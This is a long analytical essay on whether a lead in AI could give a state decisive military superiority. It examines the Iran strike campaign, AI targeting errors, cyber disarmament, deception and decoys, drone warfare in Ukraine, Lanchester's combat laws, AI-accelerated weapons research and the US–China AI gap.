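People disagree about how much AI is to blame for the strike. Arquilla calls it a "man-machine failure", in which AI used old data and nobody took the time to check recent satellite pictures. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls it a human error but says AI tools almost certainly played some part in preparing the strike. Klare thinks AI's role is unclear.

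Arquilla's argument that each target got less than three minutes of thought is weaker than it looks. He divides the day by the roughly 500 targets struck daily in the opening weeks, but many teams work in parallel, and they may have studied a fixed target for months before the war. His broader worry is still reasonable, because a staff that approves many more targets will check each one less carefully unless it also gets more people or better tools. AI could be one of those tools, comparing old and new satellite pictures of every site on a target list and flagging changes. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

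### What the campaign achieved

The White House declared victory after 38 days. Caine said American forces had achieved the president's three military objectives, which were to destroy Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its defence industry. By the official count, they destroyed 150 warships, every submarine and most of Iran's ballistic missiles, and the Iranian air force stopped flying. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it a "historic and overwhelming victory on the battlefield", as Military Times (2026) reported.

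American intelligence soon contradicted the claim about missiles. Within a month of the ceasefire, an American official told reporters that Iran still had about 75 percent of its mobile launchers and 70 percent of its missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran had also reopened almost all of its underground storage sites and repaired some damaged missiles. Other classified assessments found that it could again use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, according to a New York Times report cited in i24NEWS's *US intelligence assesses Iran retains 70% of prewar missile stockpile*. President Trump said that 18 or 19 percent of the missiles remained.

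These figures come from anonymous officials, and outsiders cannot check them. But they are compatible with the official number of strikes, because a bomb that closes a tunnel counts as a target struck even if the missiles inside survive and the Iranians dig them out a few weeks later. The targeting process was very good at producing strikes but apparently much worse at establishing what they had destroyed.

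The political results were even worse. The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him and the regime survived. In August, after five months of American control of the air, Just Security found "extensive destruction but not compliance". ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that in late November Iran was still attacking ships in and around the strait, the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and peace talks had stalled.

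Arquilla concludes that strategic air power failed again in Iran, even with AI. He places the campaign in a long series, including Korea and Vietnam, in which bombing did not bring victory by itself. He objects mainly to the hope that AI will make bombing alone decisive, but he expects it to transform close combat, where Ukrainian drones already use it.

The political scientist Robert Pape, whose study of more than 30 air campaigns Just Security cites, offers an explanation for the failure. Bombing coerces best when it convinces a government that its military plan cannot work. Iran's plan needed only enough missiles, drones and mines to frighten shipping companies, so Iran could lose most of its forces and still keep the strait dangerous.

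The evidence from Iran supports Arquilla's view of what the campaign achieved and the official account that American forces did great damage at very high speed, but it doesn't settle whether an army of machines could do more. Just Security argues that the first strikes came faster than Iran could react, but that the advantage soon faded because the United States had no follow-on operation ready to exploit the confusion. Someone who believes in AI conquest can reply that millions of drones could carry out that operation. But then better targeting alone would not be enough, and the argument would depend on machines that nobody has yet built in those numbers.

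### Disarming an enemy through its networks

A cyberattack might disable weapons that bombs cannot reach. To disarm a whole military, an attacker would have to find flaws in its software, get into networks that may not be connected to the internet, and stay undetected until the full attack was ready. The attacker would then have to disable many different systems at once, because an army without working radars could still fire its artillery.

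AI has made it much easier to find flaws in existing software. By late 2026 models were finding so many that organisations were racing to patch them. A model that can find a flaw can often help to repair it too. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated security systems. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software.

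Defenders have some advantages. They can study their own source code, run tests on their own machines without hiding, and close a flaw to every attacker with a single patch. But installing the patch can be slow. A navy may be reluctant to update a warship's combat software during a patrol, and some old weapons run programs that few engineers still understand.

A lead in AI could still matter a great deal. Suppose a military's software has 100 serious flaws. The defender's AI finds 80, and the defender fixes them all. The attacker's better model finds the same 80 and 15 more, and one of those 15 may be enough to get in. If the defender gets an equally good model three months later, it can find and fix the 15, so the attacker has a strong reason to strike before then. But the attacker cannot test the full attack beforehand without risking discovery, so its leaders would have to go to war relying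 on software that had never run against its real target.

The effects of a successful attack may also wear off quickly. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military relied on. Ukraine kept fighting, and within days it began to receive replacement terminals from the American company SpaceX. A superhuman attacker could do far more damage. The networks that carry nuclear orders would probably be among the hardest to disable, and a mistake there would be the most dangerous.

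Systems like Maven give attackers a new target. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate American systems for analysing data. Using one system should help prevent failures like the missed note about Minab. It also means that an intruder who could alter the data in that system might mislead officers across the whole force, without destroying anything or giving them reason to suspect an attack.

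### Better information, or more deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI could make war more uncertain because it can help the side that deceives as well as the side that searches. A detection system depends on data from its sensors, and an enemy who understands how the system interprets that data can arrange for the sensors to pick up something misleading. Geist therefore disputes the assumption, common among people who expect AI to win wars, that enough sensors and computing power would leave an enemy nowhere to hide.

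For example, suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and 1,000 decoys, and the attacker's AI classifies each object correctly 90 percent of the time. It flags 90 launchers and 100 decoys, so more than half of the attacker's missiles hit decoys, and ten launchers survive. If the AI improves to 99 percent, it flags 99 launchers and only ten decoys. But if the defender then builds 10,000 decoys, the AI will again flag 100 of them. The result depends on whether improving the AI is cheaper than building more decoys, and on whether the attacker has missiles to spare.

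A dummy that fools an attacker's camera may not fool a heat sensor or a radar, and one that fools all three costs more. The defender also needs some idea of how the attacker's software works, which the attacker can keep secret and change. According to Arquilla, in a 2019 war game at Fort Benning, an American army base, a small force that used AI to manage its reconnaissance soundly defeated a much larger one that did so without AI. This suggests that better information can make up for having far fewer troops, though it comes from a single exercise.

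Simple hiding methods have worked well so far. Arquilla notes that 78 days of bombing in 1999 did negligible damage to Serbia's concealed ground forces. One person interviewed for an Air Force Times report on Ukrainian drone makers estimated that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Much better AI might find many of them. Geist's argument does not prove that the hiding side would win, and a state with superintelligence might be far better than its rival at both detection and deception. But the rival would need to hide only a few of its most important weapons to survive a disarming strike.

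Even perfect knowledge of where an enemy's weapons are would leave its intentions uncertain. M. L. R. Smith, the strategy professor who wrote the Military Strategy Magazine essay, argues that judgement will matter more as machines make analysis abundant, though he leaves open whether machines might eventually exercise it. The United States and Israel knew enough to kill Khamenei on the first night of the war, but they knew much less about how his successors would respond. In Just Security's view, his death made the regime more willing to endure the bombing because it now believed its survival was at stake.

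## Drones and swarms that fight without human pilots

The best evidence on whether drones could form Amodei's "unbeatable army" comes from Ukraine, where both sides already make them in enormous numbers.

### What autonomy adds to a drone

Most small attack drones in Ukraine have a pilot who steers by radio and watches the drone's camera feed through goggles. The radio link tends to fail just before impact. As the drone dives, trees and hills come between it and the pilot, and the target may carry a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out the signal with noise.

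With automated final guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link to the drone still works. The software then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the centre, so the drone can fly the last several hundred metres without a signal. The Pentagon would call this weapon semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

Public estimates of how much autonomous navigation helps are rough. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that it raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A unit would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and crews who get the newest drones may also be better trained. But even half of that improvement would produce more hits than doubling the number of drones built.

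Software can also guide a drone on the way to the target, for instance by comparing the ground below with stored pictures when jamming has made GPS useless. But in September 2026, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication") reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

Fibre-optic drones are a cheap alternative to autonomous ones. The pilot's commands travel along a thin cable that the drone unreels behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are now fibre-optic, up from about 20 percent. But the cable adds weight and can snag, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

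That is a serious drawback for an army short of people. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit in which one operator runs five bomber drones. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator steers by hand only in the final minutes. The system helped one battalion double its cargo deliveries within a month.

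Suppose software flies a drone for the first 27 minutes of a 30-minute flight and an operator flies the last three. One operator can then handle ten drones, as long as they arrive one at a time. If all ten arrive together, as a swarm would to overwhelm a defence, software has to fly the last three minutes too.

Software also reacts faster than a pilot. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to respond to something they see, and in that time a drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers about 35 metres. This delay hardly matters against a parked truck, but it can decide whether one drone hits another in the air.

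### Drone warfare in Ukraine

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). People had doubted him when he first promised one million. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that drone deliveries to the ministry were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, which is a rise of almost 270 percent rather than the 370 percent in the headline.

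Russia's output is harder to establish. Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and its factories have expanded since. Zelensky said captured plans showed $12 billion for jet-powered drones and loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area until they find something to attack) in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). If each weapon cost $100,000, the money would buy 120,000 of them, or more than 300 a day.

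Ukraine's defence ministry counts 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January and October 25, 2026, or about 1,000 a day, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The ministry says it has every strike on video and that a government technology body verified the strikes. That makes the count better supported than most wartime claims, though it still comes from one side.

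The share of all casualties that drones cause is less clear. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, put it at about 70 percent in early 2025. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a higher figure from the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, but that figure is for strikes, not casualties. The two shares can differ because one artillery shell can wound a dozen people, while a small drone usually attacks a single vehicle or a few soldiers.

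At 10 million a year, Ukraine would have made about 8 million drones in the period of the casualty count, or some 27 for each Russian casualty. This ratio suggests that a stockpile of a million drones is less frightening than it sounds, since it would cause about 37,000 casualties. By Ukraine's count, Russia lost nearly 34,000 people to drones in March alone and kept attacking. The ratio doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because many drones carry cameras or cargo, hit vehicles, attack other drones or sit in storage.

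### How much of this is swarming

Very few of these drones swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war because people apply it to any large attack by Shaheds. These are Iranian-designed long-range drones that Russia launches by the hundred. Each Shahed normally flies its own route, and if Ukraine shoots one down, the others carry on.

The clearest exception is software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. The Cipher Brief, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that units had used it in combat more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. One hundred attacks with eight drones each would involve 800 drones, a small fraction of the millions Ukraine makes each year.

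In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) argue that Ukraine already has swarm systems and that NATO must follow quickly. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief that all the pieces existed but nobody had yet combined them into a real swarm. They disagree largely about what counts as a swarm. If a few drones that coordinate with one another are enough, Ukraine has swarms. Bendett thinks a real swarm must be able to adapt when the target moves or the defences change, and there is little public evidence of one. In a Chinese test in 2022, dozens of drones found their way through a bamboo forest, but they were not under fire.

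Bendett was speaking in 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so the small scale of swarming so far is weak evidence about what swarms will do in a few years. But it does mean that the record in Ukraine mostly concerns drones with human pilots.

### Why the front moves slowly

Drones have killed and wounded huge numbers of people in Ukraine without producing rapid conquest. One reason is that attackers have to move, which makes them easy to see. *Drone Wars Endgame* (RussellThor, 2024) argued that infantry with rifles would soon be obsolete. Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster, replied in the comments that drones had already changed the war, because they let defenders see every assault building up miles from the front. Russia had responded by sending a steady stream of groups with fewer than ten soldiers each, whose deaths would reveal Ukrainian positions. A group that size may slip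 through a gap, but it cannot drive 50 kilometres into the enemy's rear and keep itself supplied.

For centuries, commanders won by concentrating their forces at one decisive point. The Hoover Institution observes that cheap drones undermine this approach by striking precisely in many places at once. *Obstructive Warfare*, a 2024 paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, predicts that AI will make movement even deadlier and push armies into positional warfare, where each side digs in or fights from cities. Drones also help an army that is short of soldiers hold its line. In Ukraine, machines increasingly hold the front line, according to Livingstone (2026) in *‘We don’t have infantry’*.

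But the front had already slowed by the winter of 2022–23, when artillery still caused most of the deaths, so drones did not start the stalemate. Minefields also did much to stop Ukraine's offensive the following summer. Neither air force can fly freely over the other side's territory, and another commenter on RussellThor's essay thinks this makes the war a poor guide to one between states with strong air forces. The slow front is good evidence of what happens when both armies have plenty of drones, but an army that had destroyed its enemy's drones and kept its own might advance quickly.

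### The mathematics of numbers and quality

A leader in AI might have better drones while its rival has more of them. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations that put a value on each. Let A and B be the numbers of machines on the two sides. Each of A's machines destroys enemy machines at a rate α, and each of B's does so at a rate β. The losses are then:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

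Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB makes both right-hand sides equal to −αβAB. αA² and βB² therefore shrink at the same rate, and αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. This result is Lanchester's square law, and it implies that if both sides fight to the end, the winner is the side whose term, αA² or βB², was larger at the start.

Because the law squares numbers but not effectiveness, a side outnumbered three to one needs machines nine times as effective to be evenly matched. The larger side fires three times as many shots and spreads the enemy's shots over three times as many targets.

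Suppose 300 drones fight 100 equally good ones. The larger force wins with about 283 left. If the 300 instead fight three groups of 100, one after another, they destroy all three groups and still have about 245 left. A swarm that can gather quickly against part of the enemy's force therefore gains far more than its numbers alone would suggest, which is why coordination is valuable.

Lanchester's linear law, under which αA − βB stays constant, gives quality more weight relative to numbers than the square law does. It suits a series of duels, in which extra machines can only replace those that are lost. A side outnumbered three to one needs machines only three times as effective to match its opponent. Combat in open sky is probably closer to the square law, and combat in a city, where few machines can see each other at once, is closer to the linear law.

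Both laws leave out terrain, supply, reinforcements, retreat and surprise. The square law also assumes that every machine can reach every enemy and switches to a new target as soon as the old one is destroyed. Human pilots rarely manage that, so good swarming software could make real battles follow the square law more closely.

### RAND's four competitions

In the RAND Corporation study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six colleagues (2026) ask how AI would affect the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and defence.

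The study predicts that AI will favour quantity over quality. It uses the example of Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D. Under the square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so three times as many P-51Ds would have been enough to match the Me 262s. The study treats nine to one as roughly the greatest advantage in quality that anyone can expect over a sophisticated enemy.

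ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* illustrates the point with a battle between 300 superb autonomous jets and 950 cheaper drones, in which one jet kills nine times as fast as one drone. Nine times 300² is 810,000, while 950² is 902,500, so the drones win, with about 300 left. ScienceBlog misreads the nine as the number of drones destroyed for each jet lost. In this battle the jets destroy about 650 drones before all 300 jets are lost, which is little more than two drones per jet.

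The argument also rests on cost. The RAND team estimates that China's piloted J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. Suppose the J-20 is nine times as effective. Under the square law, 300 robots would match 100 J-20s and cost as much as 64 of them. Under the linear law, it would take 900 robots, which would cost as much as 191 J-20s. The case for quantity therefore depends heavily on which law is more accurate. Robots also save money in peacetime, because an air force can store them for years like missiles, without having to fly them to keep pilots in practice.

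The ceiling of nine to one is the weakest part of this reasoning, because it comes from a war in which both sides had human engineers working at about the same speed. If AI speeds up weapons research as much as Aschenbrenner expects, the gap between the two sides' machines could be far wider.

The study, which Geist co-wrote, is sceptical that AI will make the battlefield transparent, and it shares his view of deception. It describes "fog of war machines", which War on the Rocks had earlier presented as automated planners of deception. Such a system would move decoys, transmit fake radio traffic and time real movements for the gaps between satellite passes. It might also expose a few real units where seeing them would most mislead the enemy. Past deceptions often depended on talented amateurs, but software could run one continuously.

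The paper also points out that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is less decisive than it sounds, because a good answer is usually enough, as it is for delivery companies that deal with NP-hard routing problems every day. A stronger argument is that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it does not have. But a swarm could help the searcher get that information, because cheap drones can fly up to a suspicious shape and look at it from several sides. A hider would then need decoys that fooled a camera a few metres away, or some way of shooting down the drones.

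The study predicts that armies will keep letting units in the field decide how to carry out their orders, because those units know things that headquarters does not. The same applies to a drone swarm under jamming, where each drone may have to act on what its own camera shows.

The outlook for cyber defence is fairly hopeful (see the section on cyber operations), because AI could help programmers write software with fewer flaws. Swarms would badly need that help, because if a million drones run the same program, an enemy who finds one serious flaw in it may be able to disable them all at once.

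### Drones that attack only once

In Lanchester's model, machines keep shooting until they are destroyed, but many attack drones destroy themselves when they hit. A simple salvo model suits these drones better. If 1,000 drones attack a target with 10 defensive batteries, and each battery can stop 60, the defence stops 600 and 400 get through. Changing just one of these conditions gives a very different result.

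| Conditions | Drones that get through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 attackers, 10 batteries that each stop 60 | 400 |
| Only 600 attackers | 0 |
| 2,000 attackers | 1,400 |
| 20 batteries | 0 |
| All 1,000 attackers come from a side that two batteries cover | 880 |
| A second 1,000 arrive before the batteries reload | 1,000 of the second wave |

Once the defence is engaging as many drones as it can, every additional drone gets through, so doubling the attack more than triples the damage. The attacker can also succeed by finding a gap in the defence or attacking again quickly, and coordination helps with these too.

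Real defences fail at a less precise point than the model assumes, because some shots miss and two batteries may waste ammunition on the same drone. The model also leaves out decoys, attackers that break down or get lost, and the chance that either side destroys the other's batteries or launch sites first. It does not cover what happens afterwards, including how many of the 400 miss their targets.

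Ukraine reports stopping more than 90 percent of ordinary Shahed drones but only about 55 percent of the newer jet-powered ones, according to Fratsyvir's article. At those rates, fewer than 100 of every 1,000 ordinary Shaheds would get through, compared with about 450 of every 1,000 jet-powered ones. Russia would therefore have to launch more than four times as many ordinary Shaheds to get the same number through.

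### Countermeasures

| Countermeasure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drones | Ram the attacker or explode beside it | Have to find and catch a fast target |
| Jamming | Drowns out radio control or satellite navigation | Does little against cables or onboard guidance |
| Guns | Hit drones with bullets or bursting shells | Each gun protects a small area |
| Lasers | Burn one drone at a time | Need a lot of power and clear air |
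| High-power microwaves | Overload the electronics of many drones at once | Short range, and a danger to friendly equipment |
| Nets | Catch drones before they reach a road or trench | Protect only fixed places, and drones can look for gaps |

Interceptor drones have done the most to change the economics of drone defence. A Ukrainian foundation that buys them puts their price at under $2,000. If only one in three hit its target, Ukraine would spend less than $6,000 for each Shahed it destroyed. Common estimates put the cost of a Shahed at tens of thousands of dollars, so an attacker trying to exhaust the defender's budget with cheap drones may run out of money first.

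Lasers are less effective against large swarms. Suppose a laser needs three seconds to burn through each drone, and the drones spend one minute within its range. It can destroy 20 of them, however cheap each shot is, or ten if they fly twice as fast.

Microwave weapons could hit a whole swarm at once. In an August 2025 test in Indiana, an American system called Leonidas brought down 49 quadcopters simultaneously. Stacie Pettyjohn, of the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief that such weapons could knock out a true swarm, but that they use a lot of energy and work only at very short range. An enemy could also shield a drone's circuits with metal, though the shield would still need openings for antennas and cameras.

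Pettyjohn therefore recommends defence in layers. If interceptors stop 60 percent of 1,000 drones, guns stop half of the rest, and a microwave weapon stops 80 percent of what remains, only 40 get through. None of these layers has to be especially good. But the calculation assumes that they fail independently. An attack that blinded the radar they all relied on would defeat them all at once.

The drone war over Ukraine in 2026 shows how quickly the advantage can shift between attacker and defender. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, tracked how many long-range drones Russia launched and how many Ukraine stopped. Russia launched 2,500 in one week of May. By then Ukrainian interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types, and Russian activity fell over the following weeks. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500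 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine stopped began to drop. In late September, Ukraine was still testing new interceptors in combat.

Ukraine's own long-range drones have had a similar history. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reported in June 2026 that the effectiveness of the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main weapons for striking deep inside Russia, might be recovering after a long, steep decline.

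In both cases an innovation gave its owner an advantage that lasted only months. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to foresee the jets. With better AI, Ukraine might have predicted them and designed an interceptor sooner, but it would still have had to test the interceptor, build thousands and get them to crews across the country.

### Range, weather and supply

A typical small attack drone carries one or two kilograms of explosive for 10 or 20 kilometres. Its battery is the main limit on range and payload, because petrol holds roughly fifty times as much energy per kilogram. Engine-driven drones such as the Shahed can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, but they are bigger, more expensive and easier to see on radar. Small charges are also poor at destroying bridges and bunkers, even in large numbers, because 500 one-kilogram explosions do less damage to them than a single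 500-kilogram bomb.

These limits matter most to a would-be conqueror whose enemies are across an ocean. Bendett can imagine China sending 10,000 mid-range drones at an American carrier group east of Taiwan. The cheap quadcopters that do much of the killing in Ukraine could not fly that far over the sea. China has also shown the Jiu Tian, an 11-ton uncrewed aircraft that can reportedly carry up to 100 small drones more than 4,000 miles. It gets small drones across the distance, but an enemy could stop them all by shooting down one large aircraft before it releases them.

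Fog blinds cameras, strong wind and ice can keep small drones on the ground, and cold drains their batteries. A defender can wait for better weather more easily than an attacker who has to keep moving. Bad weather may even let soldiers move unseen.

Supplying drones is easy until they get near the front. Ten million drones a year is about 27,000 a day. If each weighs five kilograms with its packaging, a day's supply weighs about 140 tonnes, which perhaps fifteen lorries could carry. Over the last 20 kilometres, enemy drones hunt for those lorries. An advancing swarm would have to bring forward batteries, explosives and spare parts, and somebody or something to handle them.

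### Could a swarm be unbeatable?

The first case is an enemy that also has drones. If software raises the hit rate of the leader's drones from 20 to 80 percent, each becomes four times as effective. The enemy can then match the leader with twice as many drones under the square law, or four times as many under the linear law. If the enemy had ten times as many drones, the leader would need drones 100 times as effective to match it under the square law.

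China makes about 70 percent of the world's commercial drones, which is a problem for anyone who expects the United States to dominate through better AI. Bendett thinks China could make tens of millions of military drones, and maybe hundreds of millions. Scharre (2026) argues that the United States, which once had a long lead in stealth and precision weapons, will have no such advantage in drones and AI. His argument is convincing for the drones that exist now. It would be much weaker if one country led in both AI and manufacturing, perhaps because robots were building its drones.

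The weaker side would only need its drones to make movement on the ground as dangerous as it is in Ukraine, even if it lost the battle in the air. The leader would probably do better to look for a way to disable all the enemy's drones at once, such as a flaw in their shared software or jamming they could not resist. If that worked, the enemy would have no drones for a few days or weeks.

Drones can be devastating against an enemy with outdated air defences. In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan, which had Turkish and Israeli drones, fought Armenian forces that had few drones and mostly old air defences. Azerbaijan destroyed large numbers of tanks and guns and won in 44 days. But infantry captured Shusha, the town whose fall effectively ended the war, and Azerbaijan was fighting for a disputed region rather than trying to conquer Armenia.

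Richer countries may be almost as exposed. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told NATO officers in 2025 that his crews could turn one of their bases into "another Pearl Harbor" in 15 minutes from 10 kilometres away. He also said he knew of no NATO country that could defend its cities against 200 to 300 Shaheds every day. Brovdi was arguing for urgent action, and nobody has tested his claims, but Operation Spiderweb suggests he is right about unprotected airfields.

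An enemy without drones may still have aircraft and missiles, though. One commenter on RussellThor's essay points out that planes at 40,000 feet could bomb the larger drones that carry supplies, then wait for the small ones to run out of power. Small drones can't climb that high. A swarm of them could not defeat such an enemy by itself, because the attacker would have to destroy the enemy's air force on the ground or bring its own fighters and air defences.

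A country without drones can buy or build them much faster than it could acquire a modern air force. An attacker who wanted to exploit its enemies' lack of drones would do best to strike by surprise, before they had seen what its swarm could do.

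## Weapons research by AI, and how soon rivals would copy the results

In the drone war over Ukraine, each side's innovations have given it an advantage for a few months, until the other side countered them. Aschenbrenner expects AI to break that pattern by fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. For that to happen, AI would have to speed up testing, production and soldiers' training as well as thinking. The leader would also have to finish all this before its rivals copied the new weapon.

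### From an idea to a usable weapon

AI can help at every stage of a weapon's development, but it helps most where the work is mental.

| Stage | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Combining knowledge from distant fields | Deciding what to pay for |
| Design | Comparing thousands of versions | Measuring how new materials behave |
| Simulation | Predicting airflow, heat or blast | Checking the predictions against reality |
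| Prototype | Planning the work, steering machine tools | Making and assembling unusual parts |
| Testing | Choosing the most informative tests | Flights, explosions, sea trials, wear |
| Production | Planning the factory, spotting defects | Tools, materials, skilled workers |
| Training | Realistic simulators | Exercises with whole units |
| Doctrine (an army's agreed way of fighting) | Trying out tactics in war games | Persuading officers to give up old methods |

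Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, collected examples of how much AI has already sped up the early stages of research. Their paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, compares recent results with earlier trends. At the rate of progress in protein-prediction contests from 1994 to 2016, biologists would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached soon afterwards. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than a traditional simulation, a gain that faster computers alone would not have brought until about 2045. AI also predicted nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year.

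AI made these impressive gains in fields where it had plenty of existing measurements to learn from. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, and the weather model learned from decades of observations. Nobody has comparable data on a kind of weapon that has never existed. The 400,000 materials were also predictions. When Google DeepMind announced them in 2023, laboratories had independently made 736 of them, so laboratory work, rather than a lack of ideas, now limited progress.

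AI has the greatest advantage on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Generous and colleagues suggest codebreaking, the design of shaped charges (explosives that focus their blast to pierce armour) and new ways of detecting submarines. They estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might take a year and perhaps a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, so it would be worth using even if each was far less likely to succeed. Codebreaking suits this approach best because a computer can check the answer in minutes, whereas a new way of detecting submarines might work very well on recorded data but fail in a noisy sea.

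In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they noted that a country with one would keep it secret. Pimpale expects an early superintelligence to begin with technologies that people already foresee for the next 20 to 50 years, because those are easier, so the first weapons it develops may not be entirely surprising. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. A rival that expects a weapon can start thinking about a defence, but it may badly misjudge when the weapon will arrive.

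### How much time faster design would save

Suppose a new missile takes 15 years: five for the idea, design and simulation, one for the prototype, three for testing, four for production, and two for training and doctrine. These durations are invented, and real programmes overlap some of the stages, but the example shows how the slow stages limit the time AI could save.

| What AI changes | Years needed | Overall speed-up |
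|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 1 |
| Idea, design and simulation go ten times faster | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| The same, and better simulation removes two-thirds of the testing | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Idea, design and simulation go ten times faster, everything else twice as fast | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Every stage goes ten times faster | 1.5 | 10 |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). Design is one-third of the work here, so even instant design would make the programme only 1.5 times as fast. To fit a century of such programmes into a decade, AI would also have to cut the other ten years to one.

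The Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, is an extreme case. According to Generous and colleagues, construction of the first boat began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Even with a perfect AI design in 2020, construction would still have taken most of those eleven years, because shipyards would have had to find workers, buy parts and weld the hull.

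AI would speed up software far more. Suppose a new guidance program for existing drones takes six months to write and one month to test, and needs no new hardware. If AI writes it ten times faster, the total falls from seven months to 1.6, more than four times as fast. A country that led in AI would therefore get the most from new software, new tactics and cheap machines that its factories could already make. It would get much less, at least at first, from ships and large missiles.

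Big weapons are also hard to fix because they take so long to build. Even modest changes to an American nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If a rival's AI found a way to defeat such a weapon using equipment the rival already owned, the rival could exploit it long before the United States could rebuild anything. Generous and colleagues compare military programmes and science to two clocks, and expect AI to put them out of step. They propose keeping many different weapons ready so that no single discovery could defeat them all, though they admit that this could start an arms race. AI could therefore produce a sudden and dangerous advantage without speeding up most weapons programmes much. Such an advantage would come from one weakness in the enemy's forces, so it would be much narrower than the across-the-board superiority that Aschenbrenner describes.

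### The American lead over China

Most estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models fall between four months and a year. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put the gap at about eight months, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

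The gap between American and Chinese models can vary widely by skill. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at designing web pages and other software that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the race had been reset overnight. A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. These cyber results are more relevant to military power than the web design results.

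By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. All these figures cover only models that outsiders can test. If American companies hold back their strongest systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) supports this general picture with a study of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs of the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity its computers could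 draw, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably there.

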